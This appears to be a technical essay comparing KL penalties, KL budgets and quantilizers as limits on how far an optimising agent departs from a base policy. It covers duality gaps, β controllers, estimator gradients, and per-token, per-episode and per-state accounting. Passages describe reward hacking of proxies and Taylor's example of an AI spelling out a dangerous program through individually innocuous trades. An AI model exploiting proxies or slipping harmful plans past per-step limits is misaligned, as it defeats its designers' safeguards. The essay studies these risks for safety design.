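Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that these problems have no duality gap if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every threshold with some margin. The problem isn't convex in the policy, because changing an action now changes which states the agent meets later. But each total is linear in the occupancy measure, and the average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some third policy. The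 curve of best reward against threshold is therefore concave, so it has no dents that a penalty would miss.

The third policy usually has to randomise, as in the 60% example. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that randomising is hard to defend in many applications. If a dice roll decides what a customer sees on a website or how a car drives, people will ask who is accountable and how to reproduce the result. But if the designer insists on deterministic policies, the gap can return, and deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard.

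Even when randomising is acceptable, knowing the right multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy. At λ = 2, the agent in the three-plan example is indifferent between the drastic plan, doing nothing and every mixture of the two, so it could choose the drastic plan every time and exceed the budget. The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

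*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where every fixed weighting has this problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The required policy chooses between the two available moves by coin toss. If time in all three places earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including one that stays in one region forever. With any other weights, some other policy earns more than the required one.

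They solve this by continually changing the weights while the agent acts, so that a neglected region becomes steadily more valuable. In the three-plan example, λ would rise after each drastic plan and fall after each period of inaction, and the agent would alternate between the two in a ratio of 3 to 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward. However, a developer can't stop adjusting the weights and deploy the latest policy, because the agent meets its requirements only by switching between policies.

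A KL penalty doesn't have this problem in a single decision. Its optimum is unique, so the right β always gives the same policy as the budget. The case for treating penalties and budgets as interchangeable is therefore considerably stronger for KL than for impact.

A duality gap can also return if the designer isn't sure how the world works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must plan for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. The gap is positive in general and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. An impact limit that has to hold under uncertainty, which is probably the kind a cautious designer wants, may therefore have no equivalent penalty, even for an agent that randomises.

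### When the reward or the prompt changes

With β fixed, a larger reward scale can raise the KL enormously, as shown earlier. With B fixed, it changes only the implied penalty coefficient. But when the reward scale shrinks, a fixed budget still lets the agent move just as far from the base distribution, for less gain. Suppose a new reward model barely distinguishes between outputs, so its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of only 0.01. At β = 0.5, the agent stays within 0.0002 nats of the base distribution. With a budget of 2 nats, it moves the full 2 nats for a gain of only 0.02.

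Under a fixed penalty, tiny differences in reward can't move the policy far from the base distribution, but huge ones can. A fixed budget sets the same limit on movement whatever the size of the differences, so a designer who worries mainly about a proxy that greatly overrates some outputs has more reason to choose the budget.

This problem arises at every update of a language model, because the spread of rewards differs between prompts. The table compares using a single β of 0.5 for three prompts with limiting the KL on each prompt to 3.5 nats. The average KL is the same in both cases.

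| σ on the prompt | KL with β = 0.5 | Gain with β = 0.5 | Gain with a 3.5-nat limit | Matching β for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5.29 | 0.76 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.09 | |

A single β is equivalent to a limit on the average KL across prompts. It gives more total reward than a separate limit on each prompt because the last nat of KL on each prompt adds the same reward, so moving KL from one prompt to another can't raise the total. With separate limits, another nat would add 0.76 to the reward on the last prompt but only 0.19 on the first.

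But the single β also puts more than three-quarters of the KL on one prompt. That is sensible if the scores vary there because some answers are much better than others. If they vary because the reward model makes large errors on that prompt, the agent departs furthest from the base model where the proxy is least reliable. Neither setting distinguishes these cases, since both use only the scores.

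*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate penalty coefficient, β, for each training example. The method combines the model's outputs with those of the reference model to estimate how the model would behave under a slightly higher or lower β. This requires no extra trained models because tilted policies with different β are all reweightings of the same base distribution.

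### The same choice in economics

Economists have studied a similar choice for people who distrust their own forecasts. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, describe a decision maker who imagines a malevolent nature replacing their probability model of the world with a less favorable one. In the multiplier problem, nature incurs a penalty of θ for each nat of KL divergence from the original model, while in the constraint problem the divergence is limited to η nats. The KL divergence here applies to errors in the model of the world and not to the agent's departures from a baseline, but the penalty and the limit are related in the same way.

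If a plan's utility is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, its values under the two problems are

multiplier: m − s²/(2θ)

constraint: m − s√(2η)

A penalty coefficient of θ = 1 and a KL budget of η = 0.5 match for a risky plan with m = 2 and s = 1, because nature uses exactly 0.5 nats when θ = 1. The plan is worth 1.5 under the multiplier but 1 under the constraint. If a safe plan is worth 1.2 for certain, the multiplier agent therefore prefers the risky plan and the constraint agent prefers the safe one.

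Hansen and colleagues show that no θ makes the two rankings agree on every plan. But the best available plan under the constraint is also the best under the matching multiplier, so an observer who saw only the chosen plan couldn't tell which kind of agent had chosen it. The two agents can choose differently when the options change and the settings don't. If both plans' utilities double, for example, the multiplier agent switches to the safe plan, while the constraint agent's choice stays the same.

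In their 2016 slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, Hansen and Sargent say the constraint interests them more than the penalty because the size of a KL budget relates to how easily data could distinguish two models. That relationship gives some idea of which budgets are plausible. They see no natural way to choose the penalty coefficient θ without looking at the particular utility function, plans and baseline model, and they warn that the same θ can imply very different amounts of KL in different contexts. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (2018), Hansen and Miao also ask how to carry such parameters from one environment to another.

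Still, the multiplier problem is much easier to solve. Under a budget, the agent has to keep track of how much KL nature has left, whereas the penalty coefficient θ stays constant along the best path. In their slides, Hansen and Sargent therefore recommend solving the multiplier problem for some θ, computing the KL it implies, and adjusting θ until that KL matches the budget. They use the penalty to solve the problem they care about, which is stated as a budget.

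### Adjusting β to reach a target

Developers of language models have used the same approach. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a KL penalty. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. The theory says that each β has one optimal KL, but a training run needn't reach the optimum. To make runs comparable, the researchers chose a target KL for some experiments and adjusted β with the rule

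error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 nats and the model's KL is 12, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 7.2 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because β changes by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes about 35 updates, and the KL can be well above its target during that time.

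Researchers working on robotics and game playing had already met this problem. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one, rather than the distance from a fixed p0. The theory behind the method recommends a penalty, but its coefficient would make each step very small, so the method uses a limit instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says that it is hard to find one β that works well across different problems, or even throughout a single problem, because conditions change as the agent learns.

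*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also introduced a coarser way to adjust β, which is still in use. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) has a version that doubles β when the KL of an update reaches 1.5 times its target and halves β when the KL falls to two-thirds of the target. The default target is 0.02 nats. β must stay between 0.01 and 5, a range it can cross in nine doublings. Once β reaches 5, the method is a fixed penalty, and a large enough reward can push the KL past its target.

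An adjustable penalty coefficient therefore enforces a limit only approximately. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (2023) aims below the limit while the agent learns, then adds a second phase meant to bring the policy back within it. A developer who relies on a budget for safety would need something like this second phase, because the released model may exceed a budget that was met only on average over training.

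Such controllers have become less common for language models. According to RLHF Book, most developers now use a small fixed β or none, and TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. The open-instruct codebase uses a fixed β of 0.05. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The developers of TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to 0.

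One reason to set β to 0 is that automatic checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. But then nobody has chosen a limit on the distance from the base model. RLHF Book describes a run with β = 0 in which the KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. The final KL in such a run depends on the learning rate, the length of training and other settings that developers choose for other reasons.

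### The same β in different code

Even a fixed β can mean different things in different programs. A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to calculate its KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. Let w be the density ratio of a sampled output. Three common estimators are

k1 = ln w

k2 = (ln w)²/2

k3 = 1/w − 1 + ln w

For the assistant that went from 90% candour and 10% flattery to half of each, they give:

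| Output | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Flattery | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

The true KL is 0.511 nats, so on average k1 and k3 are correct and k2 is too high. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1 when the two distributions are close, so it is useful for measuring KL.

Training doesn't use the value of the estimate directly, though. It uses the gradient, which determines how strongly the penalty pushes down the log-probability of each sampled output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that a good estimator of KL can have the wrong gradient. To reduce the KL in the intended way, the push on each output should be ln w. Developers get this by subtracting β × k1 from the reward and treating it as a fixed number. They also get it by adding k2 to the loss, the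 quantity that training minimises, and differentiating it. Differentiating k1 or k3 gives something else:

| Density ratio w | Correct push | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty pushes down every output equally. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this has no average effect and only adds noise. Setting β to 0.5 therefore has the same average effect as setting it to 0.

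GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its push never exceeds 1, however much more likely an output has become, so it is weakest where the bound on hidden harm needs it most. If the samples are fresh and we treat a whole response as one action, k3's average push is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The best policy is then no longer the tilted one. Its probabilities are

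β × p0(a)/(μ − U(a))

where μ is the number that makes them add up to 1. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a β of 0.5 now makes the agent take the rarest action 73% of the time instead of 26%, and its KL is 2.79 nats instead of 0.92.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimators by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, training went almost the same as with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited the model's drift from the reference, k2 more than k3. Liu and colleagues also note that many programs reuse samples from an older version of the model without correcting the KL term, which biases the penalty further. Copying β from a published recipe therefore reproduces its penalty only if the code uses the same estimator in the same place.

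## Whether the limit is counted per action, per episode or per state visited

Two programs with the same β and estimator can still apply different penalties if one sums the divergence over a whole answer and the other averages it over the answer's tokens. The effect of a quantile size or ratio cap also depends on the unit it applies to. For example, a q of 0.1 constrains an agent differently when it quantilizes each move of a game than when it quantilizes whole games.

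### Nats add and ratios multiply

Suppose an agent makes T decisions in a row, which together form an episode. The episode's density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

KL(episode) = E_P[KL at step 1 + KL at step 2 + … + KL at step T]

where the KL at each step depends on what has happened so far. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives this formula for language models, whose steps are tokens. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), developers commonly estimate the KL of a whole answer by adding up estimates for its tokens.

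If the agent quantilizes at every step, each step's ratio is at most 1/q, so the ratio for an episode of T steps can reach q^−T. With a q of 0.5, which excludes only the worse half of the options at each step, the ratio over 20 steps can reach about a million. The agent could then always follow a sequence that people follow once in a million episodes. To keep the ratio over 20 steps below 100, q would have to be at least about 0.79 at each step.

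The effect of a KL budget also depends on whether it is counted per episode or per step. Suppose people take some action once in 22,000 times, and the agent has 10 nats for an episode of 100 steps. It could copy people for 99 steps and take that action with certainty on the remaining one. If the designer instead allows 0.1 nats at each step, the total is the same, but the agent can take the action at most 2% of the time at any one step. The per-step limit helps a lot if the action is harmful only at a particular moment, but much less if it is equally harmful at every step, because a 2% chance at each of 100 steps gives an 87% chance of at least one occurrence.

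Limits on single tokens therefore give weak guarantees about long texts. Many training methods limit how far each token's distribution moves from that of the model that generated the training data. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the classical bounds on the resulting error in the predicted improvement grow with the square of the text's length. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the total variation distance at each token is at most 0.01, the bound for a text of 1,000 tokens is about 200, although no two policies can differ by more than 2 in average reward.

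Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to early tokens, which affect everything that follows. Their method sets stricter limits near the start of a text and adds a budget for the average divergence so far, so a model that has already diverged is allowed to diverge less from then on. The method had the best average scores on three years of a mathematics competition at every model size they tried.

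### Totals and averages over a text

Suppose a model departs from its reference by 0.02 nats per token, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05. If the penalty uses the total, a 50-token answer loses 0.05 of reward and a 500-token answer loses 0.5. If it uses the average per token, both lose 0.001. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) argues for the average, because a penalty on the total acts like a penalty on the average with a coefficient of β times the length, and can favour short answers.

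That bias can arise during training, when a model that hasn't yet matched its reference can reduce its penalty by stopping early. It disappears at the optimum, because tilting preserves the original odds between two answers with the same reward, whatever their lengths.

The average has a length bias that does not disappear. If the penalty is β times the average log ratio per token, the best policy gives an answer of L tokens the log ratio

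ln(P/p0) = L × (U − μ)/β − 1

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and a reward 0.1 above μ, an answer of 50 tokens becomes 55 times as likely and an answer of 100 tokens becomes about 8,100 times as likely. The bound on hidden harm depends on the ratio for the whole answer, so averaging weakens the protection most for long answers. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, likewise warns that replacing the sum of log ratios with an average changes the policy that training aims for.

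Programs that use the total KL can still differ in how they reduce it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the gradient of the whole answer's KL penalises each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, whereas a penalty on separate tokens counts only each token's own divergence. The per-token penalty therefore doesn't discourage an opening that leads to large divergence later.

The unit also matters for tilting. Zhang shows that tilting each token by its advantage (how much it raises the expected reward under the original model) generally gives a different policy from tilting whole answers with the same β. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1. Both first tokens have an expected reward of 1, so tilting by advantage leaves them at 50% each. Tilting whole answers at β = 1 raises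 A to 61%, because A leads to another choice that tilting can improve. The average reward is 1.46 when tilting whole answers and 1.38 when tilting each token.

The two do agree when the reward is a sum over independent symbols, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* contrasts this with best-of-n, which gains little from choosing among n long sequences but much more from choosing at every symbol, even with such a reward.

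Choosing the best of several continuations for each block of text uses much more KL than choosing once among complete answers. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper limits on the KL of a system that chose a new block every 16 tokens. The limit was 2.87 nats with 2 candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Choosing once among 16 complete answers uses at most 1.84 nats. The reported limits correspond to about 15 blocks per answer, so with 16 candidates the cap on the density ratio rises from 16 for a single choice to 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸.

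### Two games, together or apart

Taylor gives an example of how this affects the quantilizer's guarantee. An agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. Under the base distribution, the two numbers are uniform and independent.

If the agent quantilizes pairs of numbers at 12.5%, it samples uniformly from the pairs that sum to at least 1.5. If it quantilizes each game separately at 12.5%, both numbers are always at least 0.875. Suppose the hidden cost arises only when both numbers are at least 0.875, as with two chemicals that are harmless until someone mixes them.

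| Policy | Chance of the hidden cost | Largest ratio for a pair | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs at 12.5% | 12.5% | 8 | 1.67 |
| Each game at 35.4% | 12.5% | 8 | 1.65 |
| Each game at 12.5% | 100% | 64 | 1.88 |

Quantilizing pairs makes the hidden cost 8 times as likely, and quantilizing each game separately makes it 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes each game can restore the limit of 8 with little loss of reward by raising q from 12.5% to its square root, 35.4%.

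Quantilizing each game separately loses far more over a long series. With 1,000 such games and a cap of 100 on the whole series, an agent that does this needs a q of 0.995 and gains about 2.3 points in total over the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes whole series at 1% gains about 24 points, because it can accept low scores in some games as long as the total is high. Quantilizing every game at 1% would gain 495 points, but the cap on the series would be 100¹⁰⁰⁰.

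Taylor considers an assumption that would make separate quantilizing acceptable. If the hidden cost of a pair is always the sum of a cost for each action,

c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂)

then each term grows by at most 1/q, and so does the total. The limit in the two games would be 8, and it would stay at 8 for any number of games.

The additive assumption fails when harm depends on how actions combine. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer happens to record a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could trade in a pattern that spells out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so the assumption implies that the expected harm at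 most doubles, but the complete sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilizing to produce that sequence. An agent that takes the better-scoring trade each minute also follows a sequence that was almost impossible under the base distribution, but prices determine that sequence and nothing steers it towards a working program. The example shows that the additive assumption permits a policy it ought to exclude. Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption could allow separate quantilizing and still rule out the hidden program.

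### Hidden costs attached to states

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a version of quantilizing for agents whose actions change the state of the world. Here the hidden cost is a non-negative function of the state, and an episode's cost is its discounted average over time. The designer assumes that base behaviour has an average hidden cost of at most η. As in a single decision, an adversary would put the whole cost where the ratio is largest, so the agent maximises

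average reward − η × (largest value over states of occ_P(s)/occ_0(s))

where occ_P(s) and occ_0(s) are the occupancy measures of the agent and the base policy, meaning the discounted shares of time they spend in state s.

With geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight of each successive step by the same factor, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. This policy may have to randomise, unlike that of an agent that only maximises reward. Kosoy also shows that solving one linear program gives an exact solution in polynomial time. The unknowns are the share of time spent on each state-action pair and the guaranteed value. The constraints make the shares consistent with how actions change the state, exclude states that the base policy never visits, and keep the guaranteed value no higher than the objective for any single state the adversary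 could choose. The agent then picks actions in each state in proportion to their shares.

The solution no longer has the form of a top fraction q, because an agent can't choose its shares of time freely. Suppose a robot alternates between a corridor and one of two rooms. Room A is worth 1, while room B and the corridor are worth 0. People choose A on 10% of trips, so they spend 50% of their time in the corridor, 5% in A and 45% in B. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would spend all its time in A, but the robot has to keep returning to the corridor, so the most it can do is choose A on every trip. Its share of time divided by people's share is then 10 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the corridor. No cutoff on reward can produce these ratios, because B and the corridor have the same reward.

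Attaching costs to states is a form of the additive assumption, since the total cost is a sum over time. Whether it covers the trading example depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the state is only the latest trade, the largest ratio is 2. If the state includes the contents of the file, the ratio for the finished program is 2^1,000,000, which counts against the limit. If the state records the whole history, a limit per state becomes a limit per sequence.

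### Similar actions, different states

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in where it spends its time. Suppose a robot starts in a yard with a one-way gate, and the discount is 0.99 per step. On each step in the yard, a person has a 1% chance of leaving and the robot has a 2% chance. The KL between their choices in the yard is only 0.0039 nats, but the robot spends 66% of its discounted time outside, compared with 50% for people. If both leaving rates were ten times smaller and the discount were 0.999, these shares would hardly change, but the KL between choices would fall to 0.0004 nats.

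A policy can also diverge from human behaviour in its actions without diverging in the states it visits. Suppose two doors lead to the same room and people use the left one 99% of the time. A robot that always uses the right one has a divergence of 4.61 nats from them at that step. It still visits the same rooms for the same lengths of time, so the divergence between its state occupancies and theirs is zero. The divergence would be above zero if occupancy were measured over state-action pairs.

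Laidlaw and colleagues found the first problem in their insulin simulation. The proxy reward counted the price of insulin, so an agent gave slightly less of it than the base policy did, and patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee safety, whichever f-divergence it uses and however steeply it rises. They construct an environment for any such penalty where some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the base policy. The construction resembles the yard, with a discount factor close enough to 1 that the penalty becomes negligible.

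The theorem depends on averaging over steps. In the first yard, the discounted average KL per step is 0.0013 nats, but the discounted total is 0.13. If each episode has a 1% chance of stopping after every step, the state where it stops follows the occupancy measure. That state is part of the episode's path, so by the data processing inequality the KL between the stopping states can't exceed the KL between the paths, which is at most the discounted total. In the first yard, the KL between the stopping states is 0.057 nats. A budget on total action KL therefore limits how far the visited states can shift, although a budget on the average does not.

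For ordinary text generation, the total KL and the occupancy KL are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for any deterministic environment where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets this condition because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. They expected the two to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do again depends on the definition of a state, because two sequences of commands can leave a database in the same condition but put different records in the model's context.

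Counting over states doesn't guarantee that a good setting exists. Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties outside the chatbot task in the experiments described earlier. But in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) found cases where no weight worked. In each of four gridworlds, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that exploited the proxy. As with an impact weight, the penalty has to be strong enough to rule out the exploit but weak enough to allow the improvement. In one gridworld, diamonds were truly worth more than rocks, but flipping a switch made rocks appear worth 10 times as much as diamonds. No weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first in any of 10 training runs, with either KL or the square root of chi-squared. In the other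 three, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the divergence and on how the researchers randomised the policies. The test compares only three policies per run, so training with the penalty might still find a fourth that is both safe and useful.

### What this shares with impact penalties

Impact penalties are also computed from states, so counting over states removes one difference between them and the other settings. A robot that hops to the door on one leg acts very differently from a human, but if the designer describes states by the condition of the room, the hopping adds nothing to either an occupancy penalty or an impact penalty. The two penalties still differ if the robot leaves the door open. People often do that, so it adds little to the occupancy penalty, but the impact penalty counts anything the wind then breaks.

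Kosoy's objective also gives a one-way conversion to a limit on impact. An impact measure that depends only on the state, such as relative reachability from a fixed starting state, is a non-negative function of the state, so it could be the hidden cost. If the agent's share of time in each state is at most C times the base policy's, its average impact is also at most C times the base policy's. This holds for every such measure, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

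The conversion is more useful when people rarely cause the impact themselves. If ordinary behaviour makes 1% of states unreachable on average, a cap of 5 keeps the agent's average below 5%. In the room where nine in ten people break the vase, any cap above about 1.11 lets the agent break it every time.
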